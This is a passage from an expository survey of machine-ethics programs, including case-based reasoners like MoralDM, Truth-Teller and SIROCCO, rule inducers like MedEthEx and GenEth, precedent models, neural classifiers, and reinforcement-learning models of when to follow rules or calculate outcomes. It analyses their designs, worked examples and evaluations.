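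The program's check on its inferences limits the results further. It rejects a match if any candidate inference contradicts a known fact about the new story. Suppose the program retrieves the guest story for the patio case. In the justification, the victim's death is a means. This contradicts the known facts of the patio case, so the program discards the match. Because of this check, the program could give only the right answer or no answer.

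"Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means how often the program answered at all. It doesn't measure how often each method would give a wrong answer if the encoding omitted the decisive feature. In the guest story, for example, if someone encoded the death but forgot to mark it as a means, the program would lack the fact it needs to reject the bad match.

The new version also beat the original MoralDM's analogy module, which reached at most 75% accuracy with libraries of one to six cases. Blass and Forbus say both programs were tested on the same eight stories, but according to Dehghani's dissertation, the earlier set included some of Ritov and Baron's stories as well as Waldmann and Dieterich's. If so, the change of stories could explain some of the improvement. The new check has the clear advantage of working for any analogy. MoralDM's older check compared the sizes of outcomes and made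 sense only for choices that involve such comparisons.

### Truth-Teller compares but does not decide

A program can also find what two cases have in common and leave the verdict to a person. Bruce McLaren's chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011) describes two programs he built with Kevin Ashley at the University of Pittsburgh, which are meant to support people in ethical reasoning rather than replace them.

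*Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (McLaren and Ashley, 1995) describes a program that compares two dilemmas about telling the truth. The program has no retrieval step, so someone has to choose both cases for it. In one case from the main example, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell his client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. In the other, Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, learns halfway through the season that his star player is three months too old.

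Truth-Teller compares such cases in four phases:

1. **Alignment.** It pairs the reasons, relationships and actions in the two cases. If two reasons differ, it looks for a broader one that covers both, under the headings of fairness, truthfulness, producing benefit and avoiding harm. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience and the other teams' right to a game played by the rules both count as fairness.
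2. **Qualification.** It labels each reason by how serious the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic, whether a principle supports it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involves. A lawyer owes a client more than a coach owes the opposing players, so fairness is stronger in Victor's case.
3. **Marshaling.** It selects the similarities and differences worth mentioning. The selection depends on whether the dilemmas are similar as a whole, share reasons on one side only, or are too different to compare.
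4. **Interpretation.** It writes the comparison in English.

The resulting text gives reasons on both sides. Victor has more reason to tell the truth because his client trusts him. Terry has more reason because children will learn from his example, because his team probably gains little from the older player, and because his motives are wholly principled and unselfish, whereas Victor may also be hoping for the client's goodwill. The program doesn't add these reasons up. It also compares Victor with Josh, whom a murderer has asked for the address of his next likely victim. There it reports that the dilemmas are hard to compare because a life is at stake only in Josh's.

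Truth-Teller ranks one reason above another only if the first has more serious consequences, or if at least one of its other labels is stronger and none is weaker. If two reasons have equally serious consequences, but one involves more trust and the other is more altruistic, the program ranks neither first. To rank them, a cost-benefit model would have to specify how much altruism a given amount of trust is worth.

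Five ethicists graded 20 of the program's comparisons, mixed with two by human writers, on a scale from 1 to 10. They knew that some texts came from a computer, but not which ones.

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 comparisons | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Human writers, 2 comparisons | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor's case against five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

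Two of the program's texts scored higher on every measure than one of the human texts. The table gives only a rough idea of how well the program performed, because it includes just two human texts and no person compared the same pair of cases as the program. One of the graders, Carson Strong, was the ethicist whose method of comparing cases had helped inspire the program.

The graders' comments are more useful than their marks to someone building such a program. Several complained that the program never examined how a change in the facts would affect the comparison. They also tended to distrust matches between broad reasons. One questioned whether gaining professional status and making money should match just because both are benefits. The Structure-Mapping Engine can make the same kind of poor match when someone encodes two different acts with one general word such as "move".

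### SIROCCO retrieves principles along with cases

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) retrieves earlier cases and ethical principles that may bear on a new problem in engineering ethics. The field has plenty of material, including more than 650 published opinions from the Board of Ethical Review, which the American engineering society NSPE created in 1954. These opinions explain how the society's code applies to particular situations.

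The principles in a code of ethics are hard to apply by deduction. Nearly every engineer would agree to put public safety first, but that principle doesn't specify which facts call for it. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, looks for the answer in experts' explanations of their decisions, which often link a principle to specific facts in the case. If a board cites public safety against an engineer who kept quiet about a cracked beam, its opinion gives one example of what the principle covers. Enough examples define the principle *extensionally*, by its instances, without a general definition. McLaren and Ashley (2000) developed this idea after studying hundreds of opinions.

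SIROCCO uses these links and the earlier cases that experts cited to predict which principles and precedents are relevant to a new case. It also records the order of events (McLaren and Ashley, 2011, *Can temporal representation and reasoning make a difference in automated legal reasoning?*). An engineer who warns a client before signing off on a design has behaved differently from one who warns the client afterward. A program that only counts events, like the first stage of MAC/FAC, can't distinguish the two cases.

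McLaren tested whether the links help by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked them. The full program was better at predicting the relevant principles and cases. It also beat a program that searched the full text of the cases. The comparison with the reduced version is more informative because it isolates the effect of the links, while a text search differs from SIROCCO in many ways. Both experiments measured retrieval, not whether an engineer who reads the retrieved material makes a better decision.

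### Choosing between the designs

All of these programs spare people from writing a general rule that covers every case, but someone still has to describe each case in a form the program can compare. SIROCCO's links also depend on experts having explained their decisions, so they could not be built from verdicts alone, such as the majority answers to Ritov and Baron's stories.

The designs also differ in who can catch a mistake. A person who reads Truth-Teller's comparison can see a strained match and ignore it, as the ethicists did. A missing precedent is harder to notice, because an engineer who receives three plausible cases from SIROCCO can't tell that a fourth would have changed her mind. MoralDM and its extension choose an option themselves, so their users depend on the similarity threshold and the checks on inferences to catch both kinds of error.

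| Design | What people must encode | Cost of a larger library | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching every case, as in MoralDM | Each story's objects, relations and answer | One full alignment per stored case | A lookalike with many shared details outscores the right case |
| MAC/FAC over single cases | The same | One quick comparison per case and a few alignments | Lookalikes crowd out the right case before alignment |
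| MAC/FAC over SAGE's generalizations | The same, plus a justification for each answer in Blass and Forbus's test | One quick comparison per generalization and a few alignments | Cases with opposite answers merge, or a rare but decisive fact disappears |
| Truth-Teller | The people, relationships, actions and reasons in both cases | More work for whoever picks the two cases | A broad heading pairs reasons that have little in common |
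| SIROCCO | Events in order, and links from principles to facts | New links for each added opinion | A principle goes unmentioned because no earlier opinion tied it to similar facts |

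## Deriving rules from decided cases

The retrieval programs store decided cases and search them for every new question. A program can instead process the cases once to derive something shorter, such as a principle, a ranking of reasons, or the weights of a neural network. The result is faster to apply than a search through the cases, but it may also give answers to questions that nobody has decided.

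### Four refusals of treatment

MedEthEx is a program that advises on a single medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and the health worker who recommended it must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes the program in terms of three duties: to prevent harm, to do good, and to respect the patient's autonomy.

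An ethicist scores how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). The program then subtracts the wrong action's scores from the right action's. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because his religious beliefs forbid it. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for benefit and −1 for autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists hold that the health care worker should accept the refusal because it is fully autonomous, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting and records the case as (−4, −4, 3).

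MedEthEx learned from four such cases:

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a passing virus, because of a false rumor | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
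| Safe surgery on a disfiguring growth, because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program uses *inductive logic programming*, a method that searches for logical rules covering every positive example of a relation and no negative one. Here the relation is "this action is preferable to that one". Swapping the two actions in a case reverses the signs and gives a negative example, such as (4, 4, −3). MedEthEx found four rules, and an action is preferable if it meets any of them:

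- autonomy ≥ 3
- harm ≥ −1, benefit ≥ −3 and autonomy ≥ −1
- harm ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ −2
- benefit ≥ 3 and autonomy ≥ −2

The worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or the loss of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept the refusal.

Suppose a woman refuses a blood-pressure drug because of a false rumor. The drug would probably prevent some harm but wouldn't improve her daily life. Trying again to persuade her scores (1, 0, −1) and accepting her refusal scores (−1, 0, 1). Subtracting the second score from the first gives (2, 0, −2). The third rule applies, so MedEthEx recommends that the worker try again.

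### What the four cases leave open

The dilemma has 18 possible versions, combining three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy. Anderson and colleagues see it as a strength of the method that four cases were enough to cover them all.

But 12 of the other 14 versions can be decided with hardly any learning. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, the worker should also accept one with less at stake. This reasoning decides eight versions, and the same reasoning from the other three training cases decides four more. In the last two versions, which include the blood-pressure case, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm without improving the patient's quality of life.

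The training cases don't settle what MedEthEx should answer for these two versions. For refusals that aren't fully autonomous, the rule "try again if the harm and benefit differences add up to at least 4" would also fit all four training cases. Under that rule, the worker would accept the blood-pressure refusal, since 2 + 0 is less than 4.

Anderson and colleagues write that the learned principle supports the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to do good. The alternative rule also fits the training cases but treats harm and benefit alike, so those cases don't support Ross over someone who thinks the two duties equally strong. The virus case established that a small benefit is too little to justify trying again, but no case tested a small harm alone. The algorithm settled how to treat that case through its built-in bias, which Anderson and colleagues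 acknowledge, towards rules that restrict as few duties as possible. Asking an ethicist about the blood-pressure patient would decide between the two rules.

### Thresholds or totals

MedEthEx takes in graded amounts of harm and benefit, so it could pass for a cost-benefit model. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, describe it as one in effect, with a weight for each duty and a choice of the action with the greatest weighted sum. The 2006 paper rejects such weights, and its training cases show why they fail. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy:

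$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{antibiotic:} \quad & 3a > 4h + 4b \\
\text{chemotherapy:} \quad & 2h + 2b > 2a
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line requires *a* to be more than 4/3 of *h* + *b*, and the second requires *a* to be less than *h* + *b*. No weights can do both if *h* + *b* is positive. The other cases make it positive, because the virus and surgery cases require *a* and *b* to be positive, and the chemotherapy case then requires *h* + *b* to be positive, even if *h* is negative.

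A modeler can still make a sum match MedEthEx's recommendations by changing the scale for autonomy, which is a small example of consequentializing. An action gets 2 points for each unit of difference in harm and 1 point for each unit of difference in benefit. Accepting the refusal also gets 3 points if the refusal is not fully autonomous and 13 if it is. In all 18 versions, the action with more points is the one MedEthEx recommends.

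MedEthEx checks whether a pair of actions falls under one of its rules. Once a rule applies, the harm or benefit remaining on the other side doesn't affect the decision. MedEthEx is therefore a recognition-based model, though someone must first estimate the costs and benefits. The same team also wrote a real cost-benefit program, Jeremy, whose utilities are estimates of each person's pleasure or displeasure. Other designs mix the two approaches. Hoorn describes a medical reasoner that combines utilitarianism with moral duties in a connectionist model, a network of simple linked units.

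Anderson and colleagues combine the intensity of a harm, its duration and the number of people affected into a single level on their scoring scale. If a modeler scored the convoy this way, 1,000 deaths and a million deaths would probably both score −2, so no learned rule could distinguish them.

### GenEth and the pedestrian

The builders of MedEthEx chose its duties in advance. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a successor that learns its duties from an ethicist, case by case, in any field. One example is deciding whether a car's automatic system should take over from the driver.

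In the first case, the driver steers around an object into a clear lane, and the system should leave her alone. The difference between leaving her alone and intervening is (0, 0, 2) on preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. GenEth starts from a principle under which every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises the lower limits until the principle no longer covers the reversed case, (0, 0, −2), which results in "autonomy ≥ −1".

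In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of her lane with nothing ahead, and the system should take over. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which the first rule doesn't cover. GenEth therefore adds another rule, "staying in lane ≥ 1", and narrows the first so that it no longer covers the reversed case. After six cases and the addition of duties about speeding and harm to people, GenEth has five rules.

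Because GenEth keeps its rules as general as the cases permit, some of them are dangerous outside those cases. Under the lane rule, the action that better keeps the car in its lane is still preferable, regardless of anything else. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a pedestrian, and the automatic system would hit him by keeping the car in the lane if it took over. Taking over is preferable under the lane rule, while leaving the driver in control is preferable under the harm rule. GenEth treats two actions as equally good if each is preferable to the other, so it would rate hitting the pedestrian as equal to missing him.

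Anderson and Anderson say that six cases can't cover everything a driving system needs. Adding the pedestrian case would force GenEth to narrow the lane rule, but someone has to think of that case first.

To evaluate GenEth, the Andersons put 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists, who gave the program's answer 123 times out of 140, or 88%. One was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%. About 60% of the questions were also training cases, and a program that had only memorized its training answers would have done equally well on those. On every question, though, most of the ethicists gave GenEth's answer.

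The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment. This weakens one of the designers' reasons for choosing biomedical ethics for MedEthEx, which was that experts agree more there than in other areas of applied ethics.

### Following precedent without guessing

Common-law judges instead fill gaps case by case. An earlier decision binds them in some new cases and leaves them free in the rest, and each new decision binds later judges a little more. The philosopher John Horty's *reason model* formalizes this practice, and Ilaria Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use it to give machines norms. Canavotto's abstract in *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, describes norms that many people can build up piece by piece, and suggests a robot childminder as an application. Canavotto (2023) calls the approach hybrid in *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition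 for computational normative reasoning*.

*Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) represents a situation as a set of *factors*, each of which favors one side. A precedent consists of a situation, an outcome, and a *reason*, which is one or more of the factors that favored the winning side.

For an invented example, imagine that a childminding robot has to decide whether Anna may stay up late. Her mother has already ruled on one evening:

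- **For staying up:** her parents had promised, and there was no school the next day.
- **Against:** she had been up late the night before, and her room was untidy.
- **Ruling:** she may stay up, because they had promised.

The ruling gives the promise priority over the late night and the untidy room, together or separately. It binds the robot in any new situation that includes the promise and has no opposing factors beyond those two.

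Suppose Anna's parents have promised, and she was up late last night. Her mother has already ruled that the promise outweighs a late night, so the robot is bound to let Anna stay up. School tomorrow makes no difference, because her mother didn't give the free day as a reason in the earlier case. Under Horty's stricter *result model*, school tomorrow would matter, because all the winning side's factors count as the reason and a new case must contain every one of them before the precedent binds.

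Suppose Anna's parents have promised that she can stay up, but she was up late last night and now has a fever. Her mother never weighed a promise against a fever, so the robot can distinguish this case from her earlier decision and refuse. It can also agree, since the precedent doesn't establish that a fever outweighs a promise. If her father then rules that Anna must go to bed because of the fever, fever takes priority over the promise in later cases. The robot could still decide either way on an evening when she has a fever, a promise and no school the next day.

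Unlike MoralDM, the reason model uses no similarity score. The precedent need not apply to the evening with the fever, even if that evening resembles the earlier one in every other respect. The same method, applied to the refusals of treatment, would decide the 12 versions that follow from the training cases and leave the blood-pressure patient's case to a person. A robot built this way would often have to ask a person what to do, especially at first.

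The builder also needs a list of factors and the side each one favors. WWTF, a Viennese research fund, describes a project by Agata Ciabattoni, Horty and Cristinel Mateis that aims to partly automate the encoding of norms. It would translate large bodies of rules, such as traffic regulations, into a form that AI systems can use and explain, and would derive complex norms from simple decisions.

### A network that sorts killings

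A neural network can learn from verdicts without anyone saying which side a feature favors. The philosopher Marcello Guarini built a small one, the Moral Case Classifier, to study how moral similarity might work. In each of its cases, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, with one of six motives and one of eight consequences.

The network receives a case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, its 24 hidden units, which sit between input and output, copy their values to 24 memory units, which feed into the next step. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini found that the network learned much faster when he trained it to classify a case while the phrases were arriving instead of only at the end.

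He trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Some were modeled on a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. In four training cases, someone *allows* another to die to escape such a burden, and all four were labeled permissible. In four others, someone *kills* to escape it, and all four were labeled impermissible. The network then classified all 33 test cases of each kind the same way as the matching training cases.

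To find out what the network had learned, Guarini fed it incomplete cases. It classified "Jill kills Jack" as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a blank that the network had never seen and added that freedom from a burden resulted, it classified the case as permissible. He concludes that killing counts against an act and escaping a burden counts in its favor. He calls such considerations *contributory standards*, because each one influences the verdict without settling it. This interpretation also bears on whether people need moral principles. Jonathan Dancy, who denies that they do, had suggested that neural networks might show how we learn right from wrong without them. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses similar networks to cast doubt on that suggestion.

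The network's output is a single number, which does not include any of this as a reason. Guarini says that the network only classifies and does not reason or reflect. He suggests that a second system could infer the standards from the hidden units, though it might get them wrong.

One of his results shows how that could happen. He treated the values of the hidden units as a position in a 24-dimensional space and measured how far one case of killing to escape a burden lay from the other cases. It was closer to the permissible cases, even though the network's output was "impermissible". Guarini's explanation is that escaping the burden outweighs the killing in the hidden layer, and the output layer reverses the balance. If a designer had the program justify its verdicts by citing the nearest cases in that space, it would defend this prohibition by pointing to acts it permits. (A different measure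 of distance might give a different result, as Guarini acknowledges.)

His discussion of contributory standards also raises a problem for models of precedent. Planning a killing in advance usually makes it worse, as when bank robbers plan to shoot the tellers. In a just war, he argues, planning may make killing less bad because it limits the killing. A model that always counts "planned in advance" against the killer would misjudge the war case. The builder would have to split that factor into two, such as "planned to kill bystanders" and "planned to limit the killing".

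Some later systems are designed to make the learned part easier to read. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues train an advisory system on clinical cases using a fuzzy cognitive map. This is a network whose units stand for named concepts and whose links show how strongly one concept affects another, so a doctor can at least see which concepts are connected. Large language models trained on moral judgments are harder to read because they have far more units, and the units are not named.

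### Learning norms from what people say

People also learn norms because somebody tells them. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that takes in sentences such as "You should not eat on the bus". It turns each one into a *norm frame* with four slots:

- the behavior (eating)
- the context (on a bus)
- the evaluation (impermissible)
- the prevalence, or how often people do it (unknown, in this example)

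"People rarely eat on the bus" would fill the last slot, for how common the behavior is, and leave the evaluation empty. Because the system records these separately, it can learn that cheating is both common and wrong, which a program that treated common behavior as acceptable could not.

When teachers disagree, the system combines their testimony using Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of handling evidence that can leave part of a belief uncommitted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one teacher says eating on the bus is impermissible and the system trusts her to degree 0.8. It leaves the other 0.2 unassigned, since she may simply be unreliable. A second teacher, trusted to degree 0.6, says it is permissible. The system multiplies the degrees for every combination:

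| | Second teacher: permissible (0.6) | Second teacher: unassigned (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **First teacher: impermissible (0.8)** | Contradiction: 0.48 | Impermissible: 0.32 |
| **First teacher: unassigned (0.2)** | Permissible: 0.12 | Unassigned: 0.08 |

It then discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. The belief that eating is impermissible becomes 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62. The belief that it is permissible becomes 0.23, and 0.15 stays unassigned. The order in which the teachers speak does not affect the result.

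The calculation removes almost half of the original evidence, and this isn't visible in the final figures. A designer who wants the system to detect disputed norms should also store the contradiction value, 0.48. If the system treated both teachers as completely reliable, the contradiction would be 1 and the formula would divide by zero.

### Conflicts, gaps and corrections

| | Two cases or teachers conflict | A relevant feature is missing | What a person can inspect and change |
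|---|---|---|---|
| Induced principles (GenEth) | The program detects identical cases with opposite answers | The rules ignore it until such a conflict exposes it | Short rules, each traceable to its cases |
| Precedent (reason model) | A ruling may not contradict an established priority | An old ruling may bind where it shouldn't | Every ruling and the reason for it |
| Guarini's network | Training adjusts the weights to reduce the overall error | The network has no input for it | The training cases, but not the weights in any useful way |
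| Norms from instruction | Trust in each teacher decides how much each side counts | The norm may apply too widely | Each norm's four slots |

GenEth uses conflicts between cases to improve how it describes them. If two cases have the same scores but opposite answers, the ethicist must name a feature that distinguishes them or score an existing one more finely. But this assumes that both answers are correct. If two ethicists disagree, adding a feature would make their disagreement look like a difference between the cases. The Andersons think machines shouldn't decide cases on which ethicists disagree.

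Outside specialist fields, that policy could exclude many cases. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and pairs of them chose the same action about two-thirds of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.32 and 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On benefit to the person described in the dilemma, their agreement was 0.92. A builder may therefore get reliable descriptions of who gains from an action but still lack reliable verdicts to learn from. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a logic solver to check that the duties in a dilemma conflict, but software can't check which duty should take priority.

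Real precedents can also conflict. Anna's father might send her to bed because she was up late, despite a promise and her mother's ruling. This isn't allowed under Horty's model, but her father may do it anyway, and the robot then has two rulings that can't both bind. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) addresses this problem in law, and *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) adds time and jurisdiction to models of precedent. A family could apply these ideas by letting the later ruling win or by putting one parent in charge of bedtimes.

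Missing features are harder to deal with, because nothing signals that they are missing. A robot that can't detect a fever detects only a promise and a late night, and derives that it *must* let Anna stay up. MedEthEx has no score for justice, so it would give the same advice if the refused drug were scarce and another patient needed it. Olson and Forbus's context slot holds a location. If a teacher doesn't mention one, the system fills in the most general location it has, so a norm meant for the bus also applies in the kitchen. An exception such as "unless somebody's life is at stake" is not a location, so the system has no slot for it.

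Readable rules make such errors easier to find. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that GenEth can show how two options compare on each feature and which principle decided between them. Someone who reads the lane rule can think of the pedestrian case before an accident happens. But when GenEth learns from that case, it derives its rules again from scratch, which may also change its answers to other untested cases.

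Adding a ruling to a consistent set of precedents is safer than retraining a network, because it creates a new priority and leaves the old ones in force. But a bad ruling also stays in force until somebody removes it. The only way to correct Guarini's network is to add or relabel cases and retrain it. Retraining may change any of its answers, so the builder would need to recheck all 267 test cases after each correction.

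## Deciding when to follow a rule and when to calculate

A program that has rules and can also estimate outcomes needs a way to choose between the two when they disagree. MoralDM makes this choice in a fixed way, calculating outcomes unless a story involves a protected value. Other designs learn from past results which method to use, or weigh the extra computation against how much it might improve the decision.

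### Values stored with acts, and values worked out from outcomes

The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed in 2013 that rules and calculation correspond to two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and punishments. A *model-free* learner stores a value for each act, based on how it has turned out before. A *model-based* learner stores a model of what leads to what, and uses it to work out how good an act's likely outcomes are. In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research linked model-free learning to following rules and model-based learning to cost-benefit reasoning.

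A model-free learner updates its stored value *Q* after each result *r*:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The difference in brackets is the *prediction error*, or how much better the result was than the stored value. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves that value.

Suppose a dispatcher has redirected three convoys, and each time a broken bridge stopped the trucks. If a bad result counts as −1, a good one as +1, and α is 0.5, the value of redirecting falls from 0 to −0.5, then −0.75, then −0.875. Three other convoys stayed on course and arrived, so the value of staying is now 0.875.

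Engineers then rebuild the bridge. A model-based learner changes one entry in its model, the chance of getting through, to 0.9. Redirecting now saves 900 people on average and staying saves 100, so it redirects. A model-free learner updates its stored values only from the results of its choices, so the new bridge doesn't change them and it stays on course. If someone overruled it and redirected the convoys, they would have to get through four times in a row before redirecting had the higher stored value.

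The model-free learner makes a recognition-based decision, using an answer learned from earlier experience. This could explain why people dislike some acts they know are harmless. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) cites evidence that simulated harmful acts produce aversion even when nobody can get hurt. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues) reports that people relied on model-free learning more when the harm would fall on others than on themselves.

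The mapping of rule-following to model-free learning, and of calculation to model-based learning, is only approximate. Almost everyone learns not to kill without ever having killed, so stored values must come from stories, instruction and watching other people as well as from direct experience. A model-based learner can also follow a rule if it gives a low value to every outcome in which it has broken that rule.

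### Learning which method to trust

Cushman's account describes two systems but leaves open which should decide. *A reinforcement-learning meta-control architecture*, a paper from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, proposes that an AI system could also learn how much weight to give to rules and how much to cost-benefit reasoning. Maier and colleagues give the equations for a model of this kind and test it on people.

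The model applies the same update rule one level up. It stores a value for each *method* instead of each act, and the reward is the person's own judgment of how things turned out, *MJ*, on a scale from −1 to 1:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_{t+1}(m) &= Q_t(m) + \alpha\,\bigl(MJ_t - Q_t(m)\bigr) \\[1ex]
p_t(\text{calculate}) &= \frac{e^{\tau Q_t(\text{calculate})}}{e^{\tau Q_t(\text{calculate})} + e^{\tau Q_t(\text{rules})}}
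\end{aligned}
$$

Here *m* is whichever method made the decision, and τ controls how strictly the model prefers the method with the higher value. (The paper writes the error with the opposite sign and subtracts it, which comes to the same thing.)

In one of the experiment's dilemmas, a man on a sinking ferry has frozen on a rope ladder and is blocking everyone below him. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the others escape. Suppose someone calculates and pushes him, but the ladder falls too and everyone below drowns. She rates the result −0.8. With both values starting at 0, α = 0.3 and τ = 2, the value of calculating falls to −0.24, and the chance that she calculates in the next dilemma drops from 50% to about 38%.

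Maier and colleagues also wrote a model-based version. It uses counts of past good and bad results to estimate the probability that each method leads to a good result. This version ignores how bad a result was, so when calculation leads to a bad result, the estimate for calculation falls by the same amount whether a crowd drowned or someone was mildly disappointed. Anyone building a safety system on this version would want it to account for severity.

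### The experiments on 2,328 people

Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, most of them quite ordinary for this literature. In one, the participant decides whether to buy stolen financial records that would convict tax evaders. The dilemmas describe outcomes as likely rather than certain, which partly answers the closed-world argument. After each choice, the participant read what happened next.

The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to one of two worlds. In the first, the option that calculation favored always turned out well and the rule's option always turned out badly, while in the second the outcomes were reversed. On the ferry, for instance, a participant in the second world who refused to push the man saw him fall on his own, and the others escaped.

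In the first experiment, with 387 participants, people adapted slowly. The share choosing the calculated option rose from 52% to 68% in the world that favored it. In the other world, it fell from 56% to 44% after twelve dilemmas in which that option had never turned out well.

The researchers then asked what people had learned. Someone might learn to trust a method, or only learn whether to say yes to the proposed act. Fitting both kinds of model to each person's choices gave these shares:

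| Experiment | Calculation succeeds: learned about methods | Calculation succeeds: learned whether to act | Rules succeed: learned about methods | Rules succeed: learned whether to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (380 people) | 89% | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| 3 (834 people) | 93% | 5% | 36% | 61% |
| 4 (727 people) | 86% | 11% | 42% | 54% |

When rules succeeded, most people apparently learned a lesson about whether to act, not about whether to trust rules. The design made this easy, because the proposed act was the calculated option in 8 of the 13 dilemmas and the rule-following option in the other 5. Someone who concluded "better not to act" would have chosen the rule-following option in 8 of the 13 without having any view about rules.

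Maier and colleagues offer another explanation, which matters for design. Calculation is a single method, but there are many rules, and the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. Someone who learns that telling the truth leads to good results has learned nothing about whether to follow a rule against killing. If a controller had a single value for "follow the rules", a run of good results from telling the truth would make it less likely to push anyone off a ladder. A separate value for each rule would fix this but would require far more feedback.

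The lessons also carried over to other questions. In the third experiment, people from the world that favored calculation scored about half a standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about sacrificing some people for others. The difference in real donations to charity was not statistically reliable across all participants (*p* = 0.061), but it was reliable among those who showed strong signs of learning about methods. The fourth experiment found the same when it tested participants about two hours later, in what looked to them like an unrelated study.

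The results for those learners call for some caution because the researchers identified them from choices made after the random assignment. A person who already favored calculation might look like a learner in the first world but not in the second, so part of the difference between the two groups of learners could have existed before the experiment. The comparisons of all participants don't have this problem.

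### One wagon, 125 times

Tahmasebi and colleagues studied whether people learn to trust a method in a model-free or a model-based way, which the earlier experiments were not designed to show. They gave 130 people the same dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon is heading for a junction. On the left track, it may explode in a reservoir and give 100 people a disease that kills about 2% of them. On the right track, which the railroad has closed, it may kill a colleague. Most people in a pilot study thought a rule-follower would choose the left track and someone considering consequences would choose the right.

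The task distinguishes model-free from model-based learners by using an unreliable computer, which sends the wagon down the track you didn't choose 30% of the time. Suppose you choose the right-hand track, but the computer sends the wagon left and it lands in the reservoir without exploding. A model-free learner credits the choice it made and so favors going right again, while a model-based learner credits the reservoir and goes left next time, because that is the best way to reach it.

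With every value starting at 0, a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the model-free value of choosing right becomes 0.5, and the value of choosing left stays at 0. In the model-based system, the reservoir is now worth 0.5, so choosing left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and choosing right only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The researchers' model mixes the two systems, with a weight *w* on the model-based one:

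$$Q_{\text{total}} = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

In this example the mixture favors repeating the choice unless *w* is above about 0.71. Participants' average *w* was 0.45, and most of them seemed to use both systems. When the computer had worked properly, they repeated their choice 90% of the time after a good result and 87% after a bad one. When it had failed, the result made no difference (89% either way), as one would expect if the two systems favored opposite choices.

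These effects are small. People stuck with their previous choice nearly nine times out of ten, whatever happened. Tahmasebi and colleagues also concede that participants may simply have learned which key to press.

The labels on the two options can also misidentify how someone decided. An explosion in the reservoir kills two people on average and an accident on the closed track kills one, but the chance of each disaster drifted between 25% and 75% during the task. When the risk was 30% for the reservoir and 70% for the closed track, aiming for the reservoir led to fewer expected deaths (0.63 against 0.67, allowing for the computer). Someone counting deaths should then have aimed for the reservoir, the choice that the researchers had labeled as following the rule. A controller that credits "calculation" whenever a program picks a certain option would make the same mistake, so it should record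 which method produced each decision.

### What the feedback teaches

A learned controller is limited by the feedback it learns from. In the experiments, every choice had a clear and immediate result. A real dispatcher may wait months to learn what happened to the chosen camp, and never finds out what would have happened if they had chosen the other.

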